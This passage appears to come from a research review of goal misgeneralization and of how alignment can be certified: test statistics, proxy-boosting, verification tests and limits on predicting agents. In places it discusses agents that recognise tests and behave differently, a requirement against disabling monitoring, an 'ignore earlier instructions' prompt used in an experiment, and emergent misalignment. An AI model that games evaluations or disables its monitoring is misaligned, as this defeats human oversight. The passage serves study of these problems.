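The two maze studies also differ on which feature matters more, even though both used convolutional networks and the same learning algorithm. Agents mostly chose between the red line and the yellow gem by colour, but in Brown and Young's mazes they usually chose by shape. A rule such as "networks prefer colour" therefore cannot support a guarantee, even for mazes.

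### Simplicity as a predictor

A more general theory might predict the preferences themselves. Many researchers think that neural networks favour simple solutions, and Langosco and colleagues suggested that this is the main cause of goal misgeneralization. For example, "move right" seems simpler than "find the coin".

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that almost any preference among solutions could be interpreted as a preference for simplicity. It adds that current explanations do not establish why this preference should be a good one. A guarantee would need a definition of simplicity that matches what training favours, and a proof that the true goal is simpler than its proxies by that definition.

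Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory provides a precise definition. It applies to models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extended it to reinforcement learning.

They analyse an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every parameter setting. After n episodes, this probability is proportional to the setting's prior probability times e^(−nG), where G is its estimated regret. A group of similar settings can therefore become probable either because its regret is low or because it contains many settings that work almost equally well. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the second property, and a lower λ means a simpler solution. For large n, the learner favours the group with the lowest value of

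nG + λ log n.

Suppose policy 1 is simpler than policy 2 but has higher regret. The learner prefers policy 1 as long as

λ₂ − λ₁ > (n / log n) × (G₁ − G₂).

For example, suppose running to the corner has a λ 200 lower than seeking the cheese and a regret 0.01 higher. The learner then switches to seeking the cheese after about 250,000 episodes. If distinguishing levels are ten times rarer, the difference in regret is only 0.001, and the switch takes about 3 million episodes. If there are no distinguishing levels, the regrets are equal and the learner keeps the simpler policy however long it trains. The theory therefore makes a prediction in the case that Lemma 1 leaves open, but the learner gets the true goal only if that goal is the simpler one.

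Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In one set of 25 runs, the cheese was at a random position in 60 percent of training episodes and in the corner in the rest. The agents learned in stages. At first they moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Next they headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on a shortest path. Finally they went straight to the cheese. The average estimate of λ rose from 28 to 126 to 329, and regret fell sharply at each transition.

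A developer who stopped training during the second stage would have had an agent with a misgeneralized goal. But agents skipped this stage when cheese positions varied more and discounting was weaker.

These results support the theory, but they don't yet provide a guarantee. Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between their idealised learner and actual gradient descent an open problem. Their theorem also assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting position, which is true in a deterministic maze but often false when outcomes depend on chance. And they estimated λ from networks that had already learned each policy, whereas a developer trying to predict the learned goal would need to know λ for every plausible goal before training.

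### A bias that researchers have proved

In a much simpler setting, *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) proves how training affects a controller's behavior in unseen situations. The system's next state is a linear function of its current state and the controller's action. The controller is also linear, and its task is to bring the state to zero. Training covers so few starting states that infinitely many controllers are optimal on them.

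Razin and colleagues prove that a controller's behaviour from new starting states depends on how much the system explores during training. Suppose the state has two coordinates, training always starts with the second at zero, and the controller initially has no response to either. If the second coordinate stays at zero throughout training, the controller never learns to respond to it. If the system's own motion carries the first coordinate's value into the second, training also covers the second. Razin and colleagues also construct one setting in which generalisation is perfect, and prove that randomly generated systems usually allow some generalisation.

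A guarantee requires this type of theorem, because it derives behaviour in new situations from the training algorithm. But the controller has the same objective everywhere, so the theorem only addresses whether the controller stays competent. No comparable theorem predicts whether a deep network will pursue a coin or a wall.

### Training stages in language models

Developers usually train language models in several stages, so it could matter a great deal whether earlier goals persist. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes one reason they might. When several solutions to a new task are equally good, reinforcement learning tends to find the one closest to the original model in KL divergence, because it learns from the model's own outputs. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given examples, can move the model much further from the original. The proof covers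 only a simplified setting, but in experiments with language models and a robot, reinforcement learning preserved more earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning did.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran an experiment closely parallel to the maze experiments. They trained a language model on 190 million tokens (pieces of text) about dispatchers who assign ships according to a charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. A second model, trained on documents about profit and then fine-tuned on the same examples, chose profit 92 percent of the time, so the earlier training determined how each model generalised from the ambiguous examples.

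The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 2 percent of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed the change.

The training method also mattered. In a different model, training on charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. One might expect the opposite from *RL's Razor*, but a model that stays close to the original on a new task may not keep the original's motives when they conflict.

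Earlier training can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to one model's initial training. After identical later training, this model chose harmful options in 9 percent of test questions, compared with 34 percent for an ordinary model. Another model, which was trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI, did worse than the ordinary model at first but better after the later training.

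Two models with the same measured preferences may still respond differently to pressure. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans. They then tested models with a prompt to ignore earlier instructions and give the opposing side's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that ended up neutral after a neutral first stage switched in 58 percent of relevant cases, while those that ended up neutral after a partisan first stage switched in only 5 to 7 percent.

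### From a good prediction to a guarantee

Brown and Young's method is accurate on average, but a guarantee has to bound the error for the particular system a developer plans to deploy.

**A bound on the error.** In their data, the predicted probability of an outcome was off by an average of about 20 percentage points per pair of objects. That average could mean that the predictions were completely wrong for one pair in five and exact for the rest. A developer could get a firmer bound by setting aside 99 randomly chosen training procedures and recording the largest prediction error for each. If the next procedure is chosen at random in the same way, the chance that its largest error exceeds all 99 is at most 1 percent. This bound doesn't depend on a theory of learning, but it covers only the situations tested. It no longer applies if the developer chooses the next procedure because it is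 new or larger.

The error bound must also be small enough to be useful. If the model predicts that an agent will pursue the proxy 3 percent of the time, and the prediction may be off by up to 20 percentage points, the guarantee is only that the agent will do so at most 23 percent of the time.

A guarantee about a training procedure has to cover every network the procedure might produce, including a 1-in-512 outcome. Results from small models also may not hold for large ones. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed this bad behaviour with both random seeds. Three others showed it with only one seed. It usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task, so the result also depended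 on when training stopped.

A developer could reduce the dependence on seeds by examining the particular network before its final training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on them afterwards. This too is a statistical prediction with no proved limit on its error.

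Latent policy gradients can predict preferences only over features that the researchers list in advance. In Brown and Young's mazes, these were the colours and shapes they had used to build the objects. If researchers had listed "yellow" but not the separate red and green channels, they would have missed why the agents in the earlier study disagreed. For CoinRun, a list that described only the coin's appearance would have left out "move right".

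## Testing on requirements held out of training

A developer who cannot predict which goal training will produce can still test the trained agent. If the tests are a random sample, the developer can use statistics to derive a guarantee from the results without any theory of how the network learns.

The standard framework for such guarantees is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz credit to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Under a PAC guarantee, a learner with enough random examples will, with high probability, have nearly the lowest average loss (a score for errors) it could achieve on new examples from the same source. The guarantee takes the loss and the source of examples as given, so an agent that ignores coins can fully satisfy it if every example has the coin at the right-hand end.

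### A population of requirements

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) extend the framework to cover the choice of objective and call the result Aligned-PAC learning. Its basic unit is a requirement, which consists of a loss function, a distribution of examples and a threshold. An agent satisfies the requirement if its average loss on that distribution is no higher than the threshold. The paper calls a requirement a "proxy", but it is a test, not a goal that an agent might pursue.

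The main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. A model that predicts lane position on wide roads slightly better than its rival can have a lower average loss even if it is far worse in rare hazards. Separate requirements prevent a small gain in one area from hiding a failure in another. One might measure imitation in ordinary traffic and another the probability of a collision in hazardous situations, and the car would have to meet both. A further requirement could test whether the car stops fully at stop signs, since many of the human drivers it might imitate do not.

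Developers draw the training requirements from a population, a probability distribution meant to represent everything the designers want. They then want to know whether the agent also satisfies the requirements they did not draw. The number of requirements and the number of examples are each limited. With more examples, developers can measure the agent more precisely on the requirements already drawn, but they can find failures that those requirements do not test for only by drawing more requirements.

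### A certificate from a clean record

The simplest guarantee in the paper, Theorem 4, applies to an agent that developers have finished training. They draw n new requirements and k new examples for each. The agent passes if, for every requirement, its average loss on that requirement's examples is within the threshold.

Three numbers set the size of the test. A violation counts as bad if the true average loss exceeds the threshold by more than a margin γ. The certificate lets the agent badly violate a share ε of the population, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of passing an agent that exceeds this share. If losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, it is enough that

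k ≥ ln 2 / (2γ²) and n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / ε.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the test needs 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in all.

To see why, suppose the agent violates one requirement by more than 0.1. Its average on 35 examples might still fall within the threshold by luck. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely a sample average is to be far from the true average, the probability of this is at most e^(−2 × 35 × 0.01), or just under one half. Testing a requirement violated this badly therefore detects the violation at least half the time. If such requirements make up more than 1 percent of the population, each random draw has more than a 0.5 percent chance of detecting a violation. The agent's chance of passing all 600 draws is then below 0.995⁶⁰⁰, which is just under 5 percent.

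The test can use so few examples because it does not have to judge every requirement correctly. The number needed does not depend on the size of the network, because the agent is fixed before the examples are drawn.

### What a pass shows

The guarantee is that an agent that badly violates more than 1 percent of the requirements in the population has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The probability that an agent that passed is bad in this sense also depends on how common bad agents were before testing, which the test does not estimate. Suppose developers test 1,000 agents, of which 990 are bad and pass 5 percent of the time, while the 10 good ones always pass. About 50 bad agents and 10 good ones would pass, so about 83 percent of the agents that passed would be bad. If only 10 of the 1,000 were bad, the figure would be about 0.05 percent.

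A certified agent may also fail some requirements completely. Suppose "do not disable the monitoring system" makes up 0.1 percent of the population and the agent always violates it. The 600 draws have a 55 percent chance of never including this requirement.

The margin can also let serious failures go undetected. Exceeding a threshold by 0.1 may be tolerable for imitation, but for collisions it could mean one extra crash in every ten hazards. Reducing the margin to 0.001 raises the total to about 208 million examples. The test needs far fewer examples if the agent either succeeds or fails on each one and the threshold is zero. A single failure then fails the agent, and if its failure rate is 0.001, 693 examples have an even chance of including a failure. The total is then about 416,000 examples.

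Good agents can fail the test as well. Suppose the threshold allows failure on 10 percent of examples, and an agent's true failure rate is 2 percent on every requirement. To pass a requirement, it can fail at most 3 of the 35 examples. It has a 99.5 percent chance of passing any one requirement, but only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 600. An agent that fails on 1 percent of examples passes the whole test 78 percent of the time. With 200 examples per requirement, both agents would almost always pass, but the test would require 120,000 examples.

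### Estimating the misalignment gap

Developers may also want to measure how much worse the agent does outside its training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each requirement by squaring the amount by which the agent's loss exceeds the threshold. A loss 0.3 above the threshold scores 0.09, and any loss within it scores 0. The misalignment gap is the average score over the population minus the average score over the training requirements. A small gap is reassuring only if the training score is also small, since an agent that fails everything equally badly has a gap of zero.

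The obvious method is to estimate both averages from random samples and subtract one from the other. Under the bound in Theorem 1, getting within 0.01 of the true gap with 95 percent confidence takes about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples.

Many of those examples are needed to reduce a bias in the measured score. Suppose an agent's loss on each example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the threshold is 0.5. The true score is zero. But the average loss over k examples is often above 0.5, and the score squares that excess while counting averages below 0.5 as zero, so the measured score averages 1/(8k). Testing more requirements makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce this bias.

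The less direct method in Theorem 2 tests most requirements with very few examples, then estimates the bias separately by comparing the score from a larger sample with the average score from its two halves. Much of the random error cancels in this comparison, so only a few requirements need large samples. The number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, where ε is now the permitted error in the gap. With the constants in the proofs, however, the method needs fewer examples at 95 percent confidence only when ε is below about 0.0015.

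Theorem 3 shows that no method can improve on 1/ε² in the worst case, for either budget. The proof reduces the problem to telling apart two coins whose chances of heads differ by a few times ε, which takes a number of tosses proportional to 1/ε². Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples the work. Halving ε in the certificate only doubles it, because that test checks whether any failure occurs rather than measuring how common failures are.

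### Training by reweighting requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a training procedure, proxy-boosting. Like minimax regret, it shifts training towards the cases the agent handles worst, but it does so by changing the weights on a fixed list of requirements:

1. Train a model to minimise the weighted average loss, starting with equal weights.
2. Test the model on at least one fresh example from every requirement.
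3. Multiply each requirement's weight by e^(ηv), where v is the observed loss minus the threshold and η sets the speed of adjustment. Rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Repeat from the first step.

The final agent is an ensemble that picks one of the trained models at random for each episode.

Theorem 5 assumes that some single policy satisfies virtually every requirement in the population with at least γ to spare, and that training comes within ξ of the lowest possible weighted loss for every set of weights that arises, where ξ < γ. Let ρ = γ − ξ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ensemble satisfies all n training requirements with at least ρ/4 to spare after 32 ln((n + 1)/δ)/ρ² rounds.

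In the proof, if the models kept violating a requirement, its weight would grow exponentially until it dominated the average. But by the two assumptions, each new model's weighted average loss is at least ρ below the weighted average threshold, which would be impossible if the model violated the dominant requirement. Errors from testing on single examples average out over the rounds.

For 600 requirements, with ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 30,062 rounds, each with its own training run. It also relies on an assumption about training of a kind that nobody has proved for deep networks. The guarantee covers only the ensemble's average, so individual models may be bad. If three models have collision losses of 0, 0 and 0.6, the ensemble averages 0.2 and meets a threshold of 0.3, but one episode in three uses the dangerous model.

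Theorem 5 covers only the training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's main open question is when success on these extends to unseen requirements. If the learner chooses from a finite list of policies and can measure each loss exactly, the number of training requirements needed for this grows with the logarithm of the list's length. For a network with 4.8 million 32-bit parameters, this is about 5 billion requirements for an accuracy of 0.1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua seek assumptions about the requirements and the learner that would give a useful number. Until someone finds them, developers have to test each finished agent on new requirements.

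### The certificate in CoinRun

Suppose a developer applies the 600-requirement test to a CoinRun agent. A missed coin counts as a loss of 1, and every threshold is 0.1. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting the agent's misgeneralization, a normally trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, so its loss with a moved coin is about 0.41. The table assumes that the agent never misses a coin at the right-hand end.

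| Population of requirements | Chance that the agent passes |
|---|---|
| Coin always at the right-hand end | Certain |
| 2 percent of requirements consist of levels with moved coins | About 5 in a million |
| 0.1 percent of requirements consist of such levels | 55 percent |
| Every requirement includes 2 percent of levels with moved coins | 89 percent |

The certificate is valid in every row because it covers only the stated population. The 600 requirements in the first row differ in terrain and enemies, but they are all versions of the same requirement. In the last row, the agent's average loss is only 0.008, well within the threshold. Rare cases need their own requirements, with a share of the population based on their importance rather than their frequency.

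The threshold must also be too strict for a policy that ignores the goal to meet. A policy that only moved or jumped to the right collected the coin in 55.5 percent of the levels. Both this policy and the trained agent would satisfy a requirement to collect at least half the coins.

### Who draws the population

All the theorems take the population as given. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua regard building a population that represents people's intentions as an open problem. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes certifying AI systems for regulators by bounding their failure rate, has a similar condition. Its bound holds only within a stated range of inputs, and a separate detector must flag anything outside that range. The detectors that Trinh and colleagues tried in CoinRun did not reliably flag moved coins.

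Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write requirements and search for missing ones by studying how candidate agents fail. If the writing agent's settings stay fixed, developers can draw as many independent requirements from it as they need. But the writing agent and the tested agent might share blind spots. For example, if neither represents the possibility of a coin moving, no requirement will test for it.

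Language models do tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more closely correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate what this does to oversight. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

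p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10 percent of false claims, another accepts 5 percent, and their errors are independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.5 percent of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, this would rise to 2.5 percent.

Using models from different families may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models across families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

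They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", both are wrong about one of them. The check misses cases where both models accept only the false statement. These experiments used ready-made claims, so they apply more directly to models that score an agent's behaviour than to models that invent requirements.

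### Reusing a test

If developers retrain an agent on the requirements it failed, they can no longer use those requirements to certify it, because it may have learned to pass only those.

Developers may test several agents on the same requirements if they choose all the agents in advance. For 20 agents, dividing δ by 20 raises the number of requirements needed from 600 to 1,199. The problem is harder when earlier results influence the next agent. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that if developers have learned b bits of information from a test, its probability of error can grow by a factor of up to 2ᵇ. Ten pass-or-fail results give a factor of 1,024, for which 1,986 requirements are enough to compensate. A list of which of the 600 requirements an agent passed can contain 600 bits, and adding requirements cannot compensate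 for that because it also lengthens the list.

Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure that releases less information about the test data. If results on the training and test data agree, it only confirms that they do; otherwise, it adds noise to its answer. If an AI generates the requirements, drawing a new set for each test may be simpler.

### Building the test into training

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, build a safety guarantee into the learning algorithm and call such algorithms Seldonian. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where g ≤ 0 is acceptable, and the algorithm must return an acceptable solution with probability at least 1 − δ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the usual method and applies it to language models.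 The algorithm chooses a candidate using part of the data and calculates an upper bound on g from the rest. It returns the candidate if the bound is at most zero and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated insulin treatment. A standard algorithm often chose treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never chose such a treatment, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

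Developers could use the Aligned-PAC certificate in the same way by releasing an agent only if it passes. In a single attempt, they would then have at most a 5 percent chance of releasing an agent that badly violates more than 1 percent of the population of requirements, whatever the training algorithm does. This guarantee covers the whole training procedure, even if the procedure never produces a good agent. But repeated attempts weaken it. If every agent is bad and has a 5 percent chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one of 14 agents passes is 51 percent.

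*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained, whereas Theorem 4 applies to any fixed agent. The user must also list the Seldonian constraints, and Thomas and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any behaviour that the user never considered. Sampling requirements from a population can test ones that developers never examined individually, if the population contains them.

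### Fewer questions, stronger assumptions

A test can be much shorter if the tester assumes more about the agent. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, design a "driver's test" for agents. They call an agent ε-value aligned if its expected return from every state is within ε of the best possible. For their exact tests, they assume that the agent acts optimally for some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features the tester also uses.

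For CoinRun, suppose the features are reaching the coin and reaching the end wall, with weights c and w. If the coin is at the wall and the agent prefers going there to standing still, this shows only that c + w is positive. If the coin is moved and the agent prefers it to the wall, then c is greater than w. In general, each comparison between a right action and a wrong one gives an inequality like these, and an agent that satisfies all of them is aligned. Many of the inequalities are redundant. In a small grid where the agent should reach a target and avoid water, two questions about which path the agent prefers were enough to test alignment.

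Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to check approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, provided the tester can see the agent's full policy in both. Amin and Singh needed more environments because they were identifying an unknown reward rather than comparing it with a known one.

These results depend on the agent having a single reward function over the features the tester has listed. The CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues may not have one, since its policy and critic had learned different proxies. Even for an agent that does, exact verification is impossible if the tester can only ask what the agent would do in a given state, because an agent that acts partly at random could give the right answer once and act differently the next time.

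### Agents that behave differently when tested

A test is informative about deployment only if the agent behaves in deployment as it did in the test. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call a condition of this kind the "transport assumption" in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, and point out that the test itself does not check it. They study tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous multi-step task. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure in deployment sends it back to the beginning, these results support the claim, with 97.5 percent confidence, that it has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts.

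An agent might also recognise the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that, for each of six open models, a probe of the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real conversations better than chance. At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign that the model recognised the test, so reading the responses would usually not reveal it. The test prompts came from standard benchmarks, and the probes may partly have detected their style.

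Developers and evaluators already treat the problem as serious. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked on being tested and the set consisted of many variants of only three scenarios. The set therefore also had the weakness of a population full of near-duplicates.

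*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. But it also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. An agent that always recognised a test and behaved well during it would pass all 600 requirements, or any larger number, whatever it did in deployment. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that, when agents respond to signs of evaluation, a finite set of behavioural tests may not be enough to identify which agent is aligned.

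## What observed behaviour proves about new situations

A certificate from sampled requirements covers only the population that the developers sampled. An observer could try to predict what an agent will do elsewhere from what it has already done. If the agent uses a model of its environment to pursue a known goal, some decisions in a new situation would make no sense for it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate when an observer can rule such decisions out.

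### Many models fit the same behaviour

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to an internal world model. The model is causal, so it also predicts what would happen if someone fixed a variable at a new value. Utility ranges from 0 to 1.

The observer cannot see this model, but knows how often each outcome follows each decision in training. The observer also assumes the agent is "grounded", meaning its model gives the same frequencies. This assumption is plausible for an agent that tried every decision many times while learning.

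Many models agree with the same training data but can favour different decisions after a distribution shift. The preference gap between decisions d and d* is the expected utility of d minus that of d*, under the agent's model after the shift. If the gap is positive in every model that agrees with the data, the agent will not choose d*. An agent is weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for a safety guarantee if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions.

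Theorem 1 covers a shift that fixes some variables Z at known values z. For each decision d, let s_d be the probability in training of seeing both the current context and the values z, and let u_d be the average utility in those cases. Let m_d be the probability that Z had other values. The smallest possible preference gap is then

u_d s_d / (s_d + m_d) − (u_d* s_d* + m_d*) / (s_d* + m_d*).

The observer can rule out d* exactly when the smallest gap is positive for some alternative d. If the agent sees no context before deciding, both denominators equal 1 and the smallest gap is u_d s_d − u_d* s_d* − m_d*.

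When Z already had the value z in training, fixing it at z changes nothing, so the training outcomes carry over. When Z had any other value, the training data do not show what would have happened at z. In the least favourable model, d fails and d* succeeds in every such case. The proof constructs this model and shows that it fits the data, so no analysis of the same data could improve the bound.

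### Two treatments and a second drug

In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Utility is 1 if a marker shows that the patient is healthy and 0 otherwise. The training population contains five equally common kinds of patient, and Z describes their blood pressure.

| Kind of patient | Z in training | Result of treatment 0 | Result of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
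| 1 | 1 | Ill | Healthy |
| 2 | 0 | Ill | Healthy |
| 3 | 0 | Healthy | Ill |
| 4 | 1 | Healthy | Healthy |
| 5 | 0 | Ill | Ill |

Suppose the AI will now treat patients who take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The patients whose Z was already 1 make up 40 percent of the training population. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, or 0.4 of the population, and treatment 0 worked for half of them, or 0.2. Nobody knows how the other 60 percent would respond with Z at 1. The smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.8.

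Neither number is positive, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment, even though treatment 1 did better in training. Bellot and colleagues give two models that both fit the training data exactly. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80 percent of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20 percent. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40 percent and treatment 0 for 80 percent.

The bound improves as the new situation becomes more common in training. If the success rates among patients with Z = 1 stayed the same but these patients made up more than two thirds of the population, the observer could rule out treatment 0.

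For CoinRun, we can treat the choice between fetching the coin and running to the wall as a single decision. In the original training levels, the coin was always at the end, so the smallest gap in favour of fetching a displaced coin is −1, the lowest possible value. If 2 percent of levels have a displaced coin, the smallest gap is still no higher than 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. Yet in the experiments, training with 2 percent of such levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin. The theorem covers every model that fits the data, including ones that a network would be very unlikely to learn.

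These bounds apply even if the agent values exactly the reward its designers intended. If its model wrongly predicted that a displaced coin gives no reward, the agent would run past the coin and incur the same regret as an agent with the wrong goal.

### An unspecified change

Theorem 3 covers an agent that learns that the way Z arises has changed, but not in what way. The observer then cannot rule out any decision in any context, whatever the training data contain.

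In the medical example, the change might reverse Z for every patient. Training never shows how a patient would have responded with the opposite value of Z, so in one model treatment 1 could cure everyone and treatment 0 no one, and in another the reverse could be true. The preference gap could therefore be anything from −1 to 1.

Some information about the new situation helps. Suppose the AI moves to a population of older patients and learns that 90 percent of them have Z = 1, compared with 40 percent in training. For patients with Z = 1, Bellot and colleagues obtain lower bounds of −0.55 in favour of treatment 1 and −1 in favour of treatment 0. These bounds may not be the best possible.

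The agent's model may also be slightly wrong about its training environment. Bellot and colleagues allowed the model's probability for any event to be off by up to 0.1, and searched for the worst case by random sampling. This lowered the bounds for the second-drug example from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. Random sampling can miss the worst case, so a guarantee would have to use the values from a direct calculation, which are −0.6 and −0.9.

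### When the agent has learned a proxy

So far the observer has known the agent's utility, but in goal misgeneralization that utility is in doubt. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that has internalised its own measure of health instead of the marker. They assume that when Z is 1 and the marker shows health, the AI's measure also shows health at least 90 percent of the time. The smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64.

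| What the observer knows about the AI's utility | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| It is the marker | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| It shows health in at least 90 percent of cases where the marker does | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing | −1 | −1 |

The 90 percent applies in one direction only, so the AI's measure might also count every ill patient as healthy. The bound is 0.9 times a probability, minus 1, so it can never be positive. An assumption of this form therefore cannot rule out any decision, however much data the observer has.

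Ruling out a decision requires limits on errors in both directions. Suppose Z was already 1 for 90 percent of training patients, and the two treatments worked for 80 and 60 percent of them. An observer who knew the AI's utility could rule out the worse treatment, because the smallest possible gap between the two would be 0.08. If the AI's measure could be wrong for 10 percent of healthy patients and 10 percent of ill ones, that gap would fall to −0.03. The guarantee would hold only if both error rates stayed below about 7 percent.

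The measure and the marker must also agree in cases where Z already had its new value. The original CoinRun levels include no such cases when the new value is a displaced coin. The theory does not give the rate of agreement. If the distance between the learned goal and the true one has a known limit, the theory can derive a limit on behaviour from it, but a developer has to establish the first limit some other way.

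### More environments and known causes

Theorem 2 extends the analysis to an agent grounded in several environments, where experimenters have already fixed some of the variables that the shift will fix. The resulting bound is at least as strong as the bound from the unaltered environment alone.

Suppose the shift fixes two variables at 1, and each was independently 1 for 60 percent of training patients, so both were 1 for only 36 percent. If one treatment worked for 90 percent of those patients and the other for 20 percent, the smallest possible gap in favour of the better one is 0.36 × 0.7 − 0.64 = −0.39. Now suppose the agent also trained in an environment where experimenters had fixed the first variable at 1. The results under the shift are then unknown only for the 40 percent of patients whose second variable was not 1. If the success rates for the other 60 percent are again 90 and 20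 percent, the smallest possible gap is 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.02, which is positive, so the observer can rule out the worse treatment.

Knowing the causal structure can help even more. In the medical example, the observer has to allow for hidden differences between patients with Z = 1 and the rest. If chance alone determined Z, there would be no such differences, and the gap would be exactly 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in favour of treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues analyse a weaker condition, under which this comparison is fair among patients who share the value of another observed variable. They show that this condition tightens the bounds.

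The agent's own model must include the same fact about causes, and grounding does not ensure this. CoinRun's designers know that their program places displaced coins at random, but the network may not have learned this.

All these results assume unlimited data, an agent whose choices are consistent with a single model, and an environment without feedback loops. Bellot and colleagues warn that the bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters.

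### What undecidability rules out

Unlike an outside observer, a developer has the trained network itself. The network's parameters, together with a description of the environment, determine how it will behave, so a proof could start from the parameters instead of from past behaviour.

Some researchers argue that computability theory rules out a general procedure for verifying alignment. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property, meaning one that some programs have and others do not. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to a "universal alignment verifier", which would have to give the right answer for any program. A program is misaligned if it commits a violation on even one input.

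The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every calculation, whether it will finish. For any calculation, we can write a program that runs it and then, if it finishes, performs a forbidden action. This program is safe exactly when the calculation never finishes. A verifier that worked for every program could therefore determine whether any calculation finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

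However, a developer needs to verify only one program, and can choose one that is easy to verify. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make this point about ordinary neural networks in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input has L bits, a verifier can in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs, so the question is decidable. The check may still be infeasible in practice. Testing one agent on every arrangement of walls in a 13-by-13 maze would take more than 10³⁴ years at a billion arrangements per second.

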